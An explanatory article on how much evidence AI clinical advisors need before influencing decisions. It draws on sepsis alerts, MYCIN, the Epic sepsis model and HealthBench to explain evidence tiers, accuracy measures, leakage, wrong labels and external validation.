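# What counts as enough evidence before an AI advisor influences real decisions

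## How AI advice reaches a decision, and the kinds of evidence about it

An AI advisor is a computer system whose output a person or organisation may use in making a decision. Examples include hospital software that warns of a dangerous infection and a chatbot that tells a parent whether a child's fever needs a doctor. Developers test such systems before anyone depends on them, and many systems do well in these tests. Someone must then decide who may rely on the system, for which decisions, and on what evidence. Medicine has faced this question for longer than most fields (a British program for diagnosing abdominal pain dates from 1972), and hospitals supply most of the evidence.

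Much of that evidence concerns sepsis, an extreme response to infection that can kill within hours or days. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review from August 2026, gives the reasons: treatment is urgent, earlier warning could plausibly save lives, and hospitals already record how fast patients get antibiotics. Good test results are easy to find for sepsis models, but a good deal has to happen after a correct prediction before a patient's health improves. PECARN, an American research network for children's emergency medicine, built and checked sepsis models on the records of more than 2.3 million visits. It reports that they predicted with excellent accuracy which children would develop sepsis within 48 hours, but that they need more study.

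### From output to outcome

Advice affects people through a chain of five links:

1. The system produces an output.
2. A person notices the output and understands it.
3. That person follows it or overrides it.
4. Somebody acts.
5. The people affected end up better off, worse off or the same.

A test on old records examines only the first link. A septic-shock alert that researchers installed in four emergency departments of Children's Hospital Colorado illustrates the others. Septic shock is the stage of sepsis at which blood pressure collapses. *3 Qs for QI*, a CU Anschutz interview with two of the researchers, describes their study as the first reported prospective, controlled trial of decision support for early sepsis care in children.

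*Clinical Decision Support for Septic Shock in the Emergency Department* (2025) reports a trial of an alert that used machine-learning models to identify children who did not yet have shock but were at high risk of it, once at arrival and again after two hours. The departments switched from ordinary care to the alert at staggered dates over about a year. Out of 200,354 visits, the researchers compared 1,331 in which staff suspected sepsis. Staff gave antibiotics and a rapid dose of fluid within an hour of that suspicion in 39.0% of cases with the alert and 38.9% without it. Shock was no less common with the alert. Clinicians nevertheless described the alert as valuable and unobtrusive, and the departments were still using it six months after the trial ended.

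Those figures do not show which step failed, and an accurate model could produce them in several ways. Its alert may change nothing because the doctor already suspects sepsis, or nobody may notice it. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* describes a different alert, which was sent to nurses because an emergency physician may have 15 to 20 patients at once and can miss a message that appears only when a chart is open. The nurses passed on about 55% of the alerts.

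A doctor who sees the warning may not believe it. *Barriers and facilitators to optimal sepsis care*, a 2025 review of health workers' views, lists frequent false alarms, the fatigue they cause and the opacity of the algorithms among the reasons for poor trust. Overriding a warning is sometimes right, since some of the alarms are false. A doctor who believes the warning still needs a free nurse and a working drip to act on it, and a child who gets antibiotics sooner may still go into shock.

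The choice of measure matters too. The Colorado trial measured time from when staff first suspected sepsis, so an alert that made them suspect it earlier could have led to earlier treatment without changing the one-hour figure. Earlier treatment should have reduced cases of shock. The trial found no such reduction, though it was too small to provide much evidence about shock either way.

### Five kinds of study

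Developers, hospitals and regulators draw on five kinds of study, or evidence tiers, when they decide whether to release an advisor. The costs and times below are rough and vary a good deal with the state of the data.

| Evidence tier | What the researchers do | Links it tests | Does the advice put anyone at risk? | Typical cost and time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrospective validation | Run the system on past cases with known outcomes | Output | No | Low; weeks, once the records are clean |
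| External validation | Run the finished system on data from a place, period or population that played no part in building it | Output, under new conditions | No | Low to moderate; months, mostly spent getting the data |
| Silent mode | Run the system on live cases and hide its output from those who decide | Output, including whether it arrives in time | No | Moderate; months, plus a live connection to working software |
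| Simulation study | Use invented cases, simulated or role-playing users, or a computer model of the consequences | Potentially any link, in imitation | No real patient or client | Low to moderate; days to months |
| Randomized trial | Let chance decide who gets the advice | The whole chain, as far as the chosen measure reaches | Yes | High; often a year or more |

*Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review from October 2026, describes a similar sequence: internal tests, independent external and prospective validation, studies of people working with the system, comparisons of clinical impact, and surveillance after release. An organisation builds an evidence ladder when it puts its tiers in order and ties each one to what the system may do next.

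### Measures of accuracy

The measures that recur in these studies all come from one small table. Suppose 5% of a hospital's 1,000 patients have sepsis. An alert goes off for 80% of the patients with sepsis and stays off for 90% of those without it.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| No alert | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of sick patients who trigger an alert (40 of 50, or 80%). Specificity is the share of healthy patients who do not (855 of 950, or 90%). Ward staff directly experience the positive predictive value, which is the share of alerts that are correct. Here it is 40 of 135, or about 30%, so about seven in ten alerts are false despite the high sensitivity and specificity. Plain accuracy is misleading because the alert is right about 895 patients in 1,000, while a program that never raised an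 alert would be right about 950.

Positive predictive value depends heavily on prevalence, the proportion of patients who have the condition:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

If the same alert were used in a clinic where 1% of patients have sepsis, its positive predictive value would drop to about 7%. In a unit where 20% have it, the value would be 67%, with no change to the software.

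Designers can buy fewer false alarms by raising the score at which the alert fires, and they pay in missed cases. Giannini and colleagues (2019), in *A Machine Learning Algorithm to Predict Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock*, reported a sensitivity of 26%, a specificity of 98% and a positive predictive value of 29%. The last figure nearly matches the worked example, but this alert missed about three cases in four. (Together the three numbers imply that roughly 3% of the patients had the condition.)

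The area under the curve, or AUC, does not require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect ranking. Belfer, summarising the PECARN work for clinicians, gives values of 0.92 and 0.94 for its two sepsis models. Because AUC measures only ranking, halving every risk estimate would leave it unchanged, but a doctor who reads "10%" for a patient whose true risk is 20% may well send that patient home. Calibration measures whether the estimates match actual risk. In a well-calibrated system, about 20% of the patients given a 20% risk turn out to have the condition.

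*Evaluation Frameworks for Clinical AI Incorporating Validation Strategies* (López Medina, 2026) distinguishes technical measures (sensitivity, specificity and AUC) from clinical measures (predictive values and calibration), which depend on prevalence and are more informative about real-world use. Of the 46 evaluation frameworks in the review, 31.8% reported technical measures and only 15.9% reported clinical ones.

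After choosing a measure, researchers still have to decide what counts as one case. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) found that the second version of the Epic sepsis model had an AUC of 0.86 when they took each patient's highest score and 0.62 when they counted every prediction.

### Safety, benefit and what to measure

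Advice is safe if it adds no harm, and beneficial if people do better with it than without it. An alert that everybody ignores is almost perfectly safe but has no benefit. An alert can also be beneficial but unsafe. For example, it might save several of the 40 septic patients it catches while some of the 95 others get antibiotics they did not need.

Failing to find a difference establishes neither property. In the Colorado trial, the odds ratio for shock was 1.12, with an uncertainty range of 0.53 to 2.46. A ratio of 1 would mean the alert had no effect. The range is consistent with an alert that nearly halves the odds of shock or one that more than doubles them. To show safety, a study must be large enough to rule out a harm of some stated size.

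Studies also differ in what they measure. A process endpoint describes how people made or carried out a decision, such as whether experts approve of the treatment plan or how soon patients got antibiotics. An outcome endpoint describes what happened to the people affected, such as death, recovery or money lost. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 review, found that only three of its 11 studies measured anything beyond accuracy. One was a Thai randomized trial in which 68% of patients in the alert group got antibiotics within an hour, against about 60% in the comparison group. Such a change in behaviour does not necessarily save lives. With the Giannini alert, patients reached intensive care sooner, but there was no significant difference in deaths.

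Researchers like process endpoints because they move quickly and need fewer patients, but these endpoints are informative only to the extent that the process is linked to the outcome. Studies that measure deaths can still mislead if the comparison is poor. TREWS, a much-cited sepsis system, was associated with an 18.7% relative reduction in hospital deaths among patients whose alerts staff confirmed within three hours. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* points out that the comparison group was patients whose teams responded slowly. Teams plausibly respond faster when patients look obviously ill or shifts are better staffed, and both factors affect survival regardless of the software.

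### Where the idea of tiers comes from

Doctors had this problem with scanners before they had it with AI. A sharper image is no use to a patient whose treatment stays the same. The National Academies' *Assessment of Diagnostic Technology*, drawing on work from 1977, already proposed judging a diagnostic test by its safety, technical quality, accuracy, effect on treatment and effect on health. Fryback and Thornbury (1991), in *The efficacy of diagnostic imaging*, set out the version that stuck, with six levels:

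1. Technical quality of the images.
2. Diagnostic accuracy.
3. Change in the referring doctor's diagnostic thinking.
4. Change in the plan for managing the patient.
5. Effect on patient outcomes.
6. Costs and benefits to society.

The first five levels follow the chain from output to outcome fairly closely, and the sixth concerns whether the technology was worth the money. Success at each lower level, they wrote, is "logically necessary, but not sufficient" for success higher up. A bad result at a low level can therefore stop a project early, before much money is spent, but a good one only justifies running the next study. *Radiology AI Deployment and Assessment Rubric (RADAR)* adapts the scheme to AI and adds a seventh level, local efficacy, because a result from one hospital may not hold in another.

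Most products on the market have no evidence above the lowest levels. Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, looked for published evidence on 173 radiology AI products that had European certification as of March 2023. They found at least one peer-reviewed study for 66% of the products, and evidence at level 3 or above for 31%.

### Two early advisors

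MYCIN, which a Stanford team built in the 1970s, recommended antibiotics for serious infections using about 450 hand-written rules. In two early evaluations, experts approved of about 75% of its advice. The builders found this figure hard to interpret because the experts knew they were judging a computer and nobody had measured how often experts approve of each other's advice.

Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, fixed both problems. They took ten difficult past cases of meningitis and collected ten prescriptions for each: MYCIN's, the treatment the patient had actually received, and those of five Stanford specialists, two doctors in training and a medical student. Eight outside specialists rated all 100 without knowing that a program had written any of them. They found 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, compared with an average of 55.5% for the Stanford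 specialists and 30% for the student. MYCIN never failed to cover a treatable germ, and neither did three of the five Stanford specialists. However, ten cases is very few, and every measure was a process endpoint or a check against records. Yu and colleagues left the effect on patient care open.

MYCIN's builders had meant to test it on the wards but never did, according to *Major Lessons from This Work*, the final chapter of their book on the project. They retired its infectious-disease knowledge base in 1978. A consultation meant typing answers to 50 or 60 questions, some of them about results already stored on other computers in the same building, and doctors preferred to phone a specialist. Funding also played a part, since only the computer-science side of the work found backers after the first three years. But the builders blamed their own "better mousetrap" theory, the belief that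 a program that performs well on an important problem will end up being used. Another chapter, *The Problem of Evaluation*, lays out nine steps from first design to general release, an early scheme similar to the evidence ladder. MYCIN reached step four, structured evaluation of performance. Step five was acceptability to users, and the chapter acknowledges that essentially no expert system had been formally assessed for it.

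The newest systems are still usually tested the way MYCIN was. In *Agentic AI in medicine*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026) mapped 557 studies of medical AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out tasks in several steps. They found that the evidence came mostly from public benchmarks, simulations, past data and small panels of experts.

The abdominal-pain program developed in Leeds by the surgeon F. T. de Dombal and colleagues was tested on patient outcomes as well as diagnostic accuracy. It used Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities, to compare each new patient with about 6,000 earlier ones. *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986) compared 4,075 patients seen before the program was introduced at eight British centres with 12,662 seen after. The first doctor's diagnosis was right in 45.6% of cases before and 65.3%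 after. The share of inflamed appendices that had burst before surgery fell from 23.7% to 11.5%. Deaths fell from 1.20% to 0.92%, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.34).

A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the program's effect from the effects of other changes made at the same time. Here, doctors also had to fill in a structured form for each patient, and some got regular feedback on their own performance. Blank diagnoses counted as errors, and they fell from 14.0% of cases to 2.0%. Adams and colleagues tested the parts of the system separately in half the centres. Doctors who had only the paper forms improved from 45.7% to 56.7%, and the figure with forms and computers was 64.8%, so more than half of the improvement came without any advice from the computer.

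## Retrospective validation: testing on past cases

Yu and colleagues tested MYCIN on ten patients whose treatment was already over. Developers now do the same with thousands or millions of records. For a sepsis alert the procedure runs roughly as follows:

1. Choose the cases. The team extracts, say, 100,000 past hospital stays and decides which to leave out, such as children or patients with missing blood tests.
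2. Define the correct answer. Few records state outright whether a patient truly had sepsis, so the team picks a stand-in, called a label. It might be a billing code, a formula applied to test results and drug orders, or the verdict of doctors who reread the chart.
3. Hold some cases back. The model learns from perhaps 70,000 stays, the team compares versions of it on another 10,000, and nobody touches the last 20,000 until the end. All the stays of one patient belong in the same group. Otherwise the model may do well by recognising the patient.
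4. Run the system on the held-back cases, giving it only what the hospital knew at the moment of each prediction.
5. Score the output against the labels, using measures such as sensitivity, positive predictive value and AUC.

Nearly every system is tested on past cases first because their outcomes are already known. A live study of deaths within a year takes more than a year, while the same test on old records may take an afternoon of computing once the data is clean. The test doesn't change anyone's care, so even a bad model harms no one. Old records also help with rare conditions, since a hospital that sees ten cases a year has a hundred on file after a decade.

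### Leaks and easy cases

Leakage means that the test gives the model information it would not have in time for its prediction to be useful. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested the Epic sepsis model for this on 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The AUC was 0.62 for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, but fell close to 0.5, which is chance, for those made before anyone had ordered a blood culture. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders tests and drugs, which leave traces in the record. A model can score respectably by picking up those traces without giving the doctor any new information.

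Test cases can also be cleaner than real ones. Google's system for detecting diabetic eye disease matched specialists on archived photographs of the retina. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System*, then watched nurses use it in Thai clinics, where many rooms were too bright for good photographs. The system rejected 21% of the first 1,838 images as ungradable. Such rejections cannot lower the system's score on a test set that contains only gradable photographs.

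Both faults appeared on a large scale in models built during the COVID-19 pandemic. In *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate for COVID-19*, Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2021) reviewed models that read chest images. They started with 2,212 papers, kept the 62 that passed a quality screen, and found that none of the models in those 62 was fit for clinical use. Some teams had taken their COVID-19 images from adults and their comparison images from a collection of children aged one to five, so a model could do well by telling adults from children. Others had merged public collections that contained one another's images, so copies of the same scan ended up in both the training and the test set.

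Models that predicted the course of the illness did little better. In the final update of *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19*, Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues assessed 606 of them and rated 545 at high risk of bias. One recurring fault was excluding patients who were still in hospital when the study ended, which removes long, uncertain illnesses and leaves the people who recovered or died quickly. These models date from the first years of the pandemic, and the technology has improved greatly since, but a newer model tested on the same data would also look better than it is.

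### Wrong labels and altered outcomes

A test without data leaks can still score a system against the wrong outcome. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) describe the best-known case in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. American health systems used a commercial program to find patients who needed extra help with complex illnesses. Health records don't measure need directly, so the program predicted the next year's health costs instead. Its cost predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients, so it would have passed a validation against costs.

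But the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients. At the score that automatically put patients forward for the extra help, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients put forward automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. They could see the problem because they had diagnoses and test results to compare with the scores. Any developer with similar records could run the same check with few resources.

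Sometimes the recorded outcome is accurate but past treatment has changed it. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network had the best AUC, 0.86 against 0.77 for a simple statistical model. But another model, whose rules people could read, had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death from pneumonia. The data did show this pattern, because hospitals sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Sending them home because of this pattern would have removed the treatment that produced it. The team suspected that the neural network had learned the same pattern, so they used the simple model.

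Testing on held-back cases does not catch this error. Those patients were treated at the same hospitals under the same practices, so learning the asthma rule improves a model's score on them.

In some fields, the past decision can make the outcome needed for the test impossible to observe. A court never learns whether a defendant it kept in jail would have fled, and a bank never learns whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) partly overcomes this problem for bail by using the fact that some judges release many more people than others. Without a method of this kind, the test covers only the people whom earlier decision-makers released or approved.

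### The best of many models

Suppose a team builds 50 versions of a model, each of which would be correct for 80% of patients in the long run, and tests them all on the same 200 cases. Chance gives the scores a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 200), or about 2.8 percentage points. If the versions make unrelated mistakes, the best of the 50 will typically score around 86%. A team that reports this figure overstates its model's accuracy by about six points, perhaps without realizing it.

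How much this matters in practice is less clear. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) studied more than a hundred Kaggle contests, in which entrants tune their models against one set of cases and the organisers rank them on another. They found little evidence that scores were seriously inflated. One plausible reason is that rival models tend to fail on the same cases, so a model is less likely to come out ahead by luck. Medical test sets are often far smaller than Kaggle's, though, so the finding may not apply to them. Testing the winning model on fresh cases shows whether its score was inflated.

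### Question sets for language models

Most tests of medical chatbots also belong to this tier, because the cases are fixed, somebody wrote the marking scheme in advance, and nobody acts on the output.

The first such tests were exams. MedQA, public since 2020, consists of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. Bruce (2026), in *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*, reports that OpenEvidence's Darwin model got every question right. But doctors who rechecked the questions for Google's *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (Saab, Tu and colleagues, 2024) found 7.4% of them unfit for use because of missing information, wrong answers or ambiguity. If OpenEvidence used the original answer key, Darwin had to match its mistakes to get a perfect score. That is easier for a model that was trained on the questions, which is how leakage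 usually happens with language models. Exam questions also differ from real cases in that they put every relevant fact into one paragraph and list the possible answers.

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, uses conversations instead of answer options. According to OpenAI's forum page *Introducing HealthBench*, it has 5,000 conversations and was built with 262 physicians from 60 countries. For each conversation, physicians wrote a rubric that assigns points to things a reply should or should not do. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) says the company's health rubrics assess accuracy, safety, communication, awareness of context, completeness and whether replies send people to a doctor when they need one. A second model grades the replies. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that this grader, GPT-4.1, agreed with doctors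 about as often as doctors agreed with each other.

A reply's score is the points it earned divided by the most it could have earned. Suppose a rubric for a question about a feverish newborn gives 10 points for telling the parent to get the baby seen today, 5 for asking about other symptoms, 3 for plain language, and minus 8 for suggesting aspirin, which is dangerous for children. A clear reply that tells the parent to get the baby seen today but also suggests aspirin earns 10 + 3 − 8 = 5 points out of 18. A reply that earns only the points for asking about symptoms also gets 5. Both score 28%, so an average over thousands of conversations does not distinguish the dangerous reply from the incomplete one.

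OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives scores for the original set, two variants of it and a 2026 successor, HealthBench Professional:

| Question set | Contents | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | The 5,000 conversations | 56.5 | 57.0 | 58.3 |
| HealthBench Hard | A difficult subset | 31.5 | 33.1 | 36.6 |
| HealthBench Consensus | Only criteria that several physicians agreed on | 95.6 | 95.5 | 95.5 |
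| HealthBench Professional | Tasks from clinicians' own work | 51.8 | 60.5 | 64.7 |

These figures include a correction for length, because a longer reply has more chances to meet a rubric item. On HealthBench Professional, a model loses 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Astra's replies averaged 3,185 characters, so the correction lowered its score from 68.2 to 64.7. The test set-up also affects scores. OpenAI revised Astra's scores 19 days after publishing the card because it had misconfigured the original runs.

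The original HealthBench barely distinguishes the three models any more. OpenAI believes it is near a noise ceiling, where the remaining lost points reflect flaws in the test more than in the model. OpenAI recommends the Professional version, partly because scores on it have risen along with scores on the company's other internal evaluations. That is a reason to prefer one test to the other, but it isn't evidence about patient outcomes.

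Results also depend on who picked the cases. According to the paper *HealthBench Professional*, OpenAI chose its cases partly because they were difficult for its own leading models. About a third came from physicians who were looking for weaknesses, and the hardest conversations appear 3.5 times as often as they otherwise would, as Becker's Physician Leadership's *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* reports. On this set, GPT-5.4 running in OpenAI's product for clinicians scored 59.0, while physicians with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7.

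In tests covering 6,924 conversations before the product's release, physicians rated 99.6% of responses safe and accurate, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI introduces ChatGPT for Clinicians and HealthBench Professional*. Both this figure and the 59.0 are correct, but they measure different things. The 59.0 comes from a test set that over-represents hard cases and gives marks for completeness, while the 99.6% comes from asking whether a reply was acceptable. Neither measures how often the product will fail a particular hospital's staff.

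A better score does not rule out serious faults, either. Diaz (2026), in *Google’s health AI agent tops Gemini but carries safety gaps*, describes a study in which Google's specialised agent beat the company's general model on personal health tasks but left safety gaps in 17% of its summaries. Fan and colleagues found that most studies of medical agents emphasise task-level measures such as accuracy, and report less consistently whether the system chose the right tool or recovered from an error.

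The largest omission from rubric-based tests is the person asking. These tests score the reply to a prewritten message, but real users leave out information and misread answers. In some experiments, users with a chatbot have done worse than the chatbot alone. Developers can get closer to real use by replaying real conversations through a new model, although the recorded user cannot react to the new replies.

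### Agreement with past decisions

Many retrospective studies treat the clinician's decision as the correct answer. They measure agreement, which equals correctness only if the clinicians were always right. Suppose the clinicians were right in 80% of cases. A perfect system would then agree with them 80% of the time, and a system that always agreed would repeat all their mistakes. A system with 90% agreement could be right in anything from 70% to 90% of cases, depending on whether it disagreed with the clinicians when they were right or wrong. The 500-case comparison behind Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals measured agreement.

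The most informative cases are those where the advisor and the doctor disagree, because the advisor can only help or harm by changing what the doctor would have done. Researchers can give those cases to specialists who do not know which answer came from the machine, as Yu and colleagues did with MYCIN. Better still, they can check later findings, such as a biopsy result. But they can see only the consequences of the treatment the patient actually had.

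### What a good result permits

Most of these faults make the system look better than it is. A model that does badly even with clean cases and leaked clues is unlikely to do better on a busy ward, so a poor result is usually reason enough to reject it. Incorrect labels are the main exception. If doctors missed some cases of sepsis and the model detected them, the test counts its correct alerts as false alarms. Somebody should therefore reread a sample of the apparent errors before rejecting the model.

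A good retrospective result, like one at any low level of Fryback and Thornbury's scheme, justifies only the next study, on data from elsewhere or on live cases with the output hidden from anyone who might act on it. Muneer, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Foundation Models in Biomedical Imaging* that models that read medical images often lose accuracy on outside data. *Evaluation Frameworks for Clinical AI* likewise treats held-back cases from the developer's own data as suitable only for the development phase. Only 11.4% of the frameworks it reviewed earned its top rating, which went to those that demand independent outside data and also consider study design.

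## External validation: testing where the system was not built

*Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* (Riley, Archer and colleagues, 2024) divides external validation into five steps: find suitable data from a hospital, country or period that the developers did not use, run the model on it, measure how well it predicts, judge whether it would improve decisions, and report the results. The model stays unchanged throughout, because refitting it to the new data would mean testing a different model.

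The new data can differ in time, place or both. Temporal validation uses later patients from the same hospital or a similar one, and shows whether the model's performance has declined over time. Geographic validation uses patients from other hospitals or countries. Local validation uses patients from the place that plans to use the system, so a developer cannot do it once for every buyer.

All of these need at least 100 to 200 cases of the rarer outcome, according to a rule of thumb cited in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023). That takes 2,000 to 4,000 patients if 5% have sepsis, and 10,000 to 20,000 if 1% do.

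Researchers have to measure discrimination (how well the model ranks patients by risk, usually as an AUC) separately from calibration (how closely predicted risks match actual rates), because one can stay stable while the other gets much worse. Van Calster and colleagues describe how EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths after heart surgery, performed on 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. Its AUC moved between 0.79 and 0.85 with no steady decline. But at the start it predicted an average risk of 5.6% when 4.1% of patients died, and by the end it predicted 7.6%, nearly three times the actual death rate of 2.8%.

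It is not enough for a model's predictions to be correct on average, because they can still be wrong for some groups of patients. Riley and colleagues tested a model that predicts the risk of death after a heart attack on 38,642 new patients. Total deaths came within about 1% of the number predicted, yet the model overestimated the risk for patients whose predicted risk was above 20%.

### Why results travel badly

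The simplest reason is that a disease can be rarer in the new place. The alert from the earlier example, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, is right about 30% of the time where 5% of patients have sepsis, but only about 7% of the time in a clinic where 1% do. Staff in that clinic see about twelve false alarms for every correct alert, instead of two or three.

Risk estimates go wrong in the same way. Suppose a model is well calibrated in a hospital where 5% of patients have sepsis, and it gives one patient a 20% risk. That patient's odds of sepsis (1 to 4) are 4.75 times the hospital's overall odds (1 to 19). In the clinic where 1% have sepsis, the overall odds are 1 to 99, so a patient with the same findings would have odds of 4.75 to 99, a risk of about 4.6%, but the model would still estimate 20%.

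This arithmetic assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same in the new setting, and often they don't. Patients there may be more alike, which makes them harder to rank. Ranking a ward full of frail 80-year-olds is much harder than telling a frail 80-year-old from a healthy 30-year-old. Van Calster and colleagues cite a test of 104 models for cardiovascular disease whose median AUC fell from 0.76 in the data used to build them to 0.64 in outside data. Adjusting for the narrower mix of patients raised it to 0.68, so case mix explained about a third of the fall.

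Equipment matters too. One deep-learning model that read hip X-rays for fractures had an AUC of 0.78 on images held back from training. When researchers compared fracture and non-fracture patients of similar age, sex, weight and symptoms, the AUC fell to 0.67. When they also matched patients on details such as the scanner and how urgently the doctor had ordered the image, it fell to 0.52, barely better than chance. The model had apparently learned a good deal about which machines were used to X-ray broken hips, and this raised its original score because the held-back images came from the same machines.

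Differences in record-keeping are harder to spot. In a study of ovarian tumours at 19 hospitals, the share of patients recorded as using hormonal therapy ranged from about 0% to 20% depending on which clinician had asked. Some clinicians asked more thoroughly than others, and they disagreed about what counted as hormonal therapy. If a model uses this answer as an input, the input in effect means something different for each clinician.

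### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems makes the software that holds the electronic records of more than half of American patients. In 2018 it released a sepsis model inside that software, and hundreds of hospitals adopted the model. Epic had built and checked it on 405,000 patient encounters, and reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83.

In 2021 a University of Michigan team published an outside test of Epic's sepsis model. According to the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, the sample covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients over ten months in 2018 and 2019, with sepsis in 2,552 stays. The AUC was 0.63. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model missed 1,709 sepsis cases (67%) while raising alerts on 18% of all patients. An alert was right 12% of the time, so staff would have had to assess eight patients to find one with sepsis. Epic has since released a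 new version, but more than 100 organisations were still using the old one in August 2025.

The move to a new hospital only partly explains the lower AUC. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic counted cases as sepsis if hospitals billed them as sepsis, and dated onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the government's and excluded scores that came after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two teams defined sepsis and its onset differently.

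Changing only the definition of the outcome can change a model's AUC substantially. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested Epic's newer model on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts. For the same patients and software, the AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard sepsis definitions they used.

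Epic disputed the Michigan result. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the company called the set-up hypothetical, said hospitals need to tune the model before using it, and objected that the threshold was low, suited to a rapid-response team that wants to flag more possible cases. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model* reports that Epic also cited a sample of 11,500 patients in which use of the system was associated with a 4% reduction in sepsis deaths.

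The objection about the threshold is weak. AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, and a higher one would have reduced false alarms but missed more than the 67% of sepsis cases the model already missed. Epic's better argument was that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. The Michigan team had already reported these 183 patients, who had sepsis and had not received antibiotics promptly. They made up 7% of the sepsis cases, and the model alerted on 6,971 patients in total, or about 38 for each of the 183. Whether the alerts are worthwhile depends on what an assessment costs and how much earlier treatment helps, and an accuracy study doesn't measure either.

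Tuttle and colleagues found that published AUCs from later tests of the original model ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, or from slightly worse than guessing to as good as Epic had claimed. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, across nine hospitals, the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. This may be because very sick patients can look septic even when they are not.

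In the Michigan test described earlier, Kamran and colleagues found little sign that the model detected sepsis before doctors did. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the AUC was 0.87 when the researchers counted predictions from the whole stay. A hospital that saw only that figure would not have known that the system mostly flagged patients whose doctors already suspected sepsis.

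### The revised model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, using a different kind of model that each hospital can retrain on its own records. Epic's own tests at three sites gave AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 encounters at four health systems just after each had switched to it. Each hospital chooses its own alert threshold, so they compared the sites using the threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases at each one.

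| Health system | Patients with sepsis | AUC | Score that catches 60% of cases | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 88% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare, Atlanta | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 96% | 20% |

The new version outperformed the old one at every site. The old version, running in the background at the same sites, had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84. This time, the results also confirmed the developer's figures.

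The sites still differ a great deal, and prevalence doesn't explain the differences. Sepsis was less than half as common at MetroHealth as at Michigan, yet an alert at MetroHealth was more likely to be right, because the model was much less likely to flag patients without sepsis. With Michigan's specificity, MetroHealth's positive predictive value would have been about 6%. The difference in thresholds is more worrying, because if Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, and the software would not have warned anyone.

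The new version is also better than the old at predicting sepsis before clinicians suspect it. When Wong and colleagues counted only predictions made before a clinician had ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test (a blood test ordered when sepsis is suspected), the AUCs fell only to between 0.80 and 0.90. Dutta and colleagues found that excluding predictions made after the first order for antibiotics or a culture made little or no difference, but excluding those made after the first lactate order cut the AUC from 0.89 to 0.75 on the definition used to train the model.

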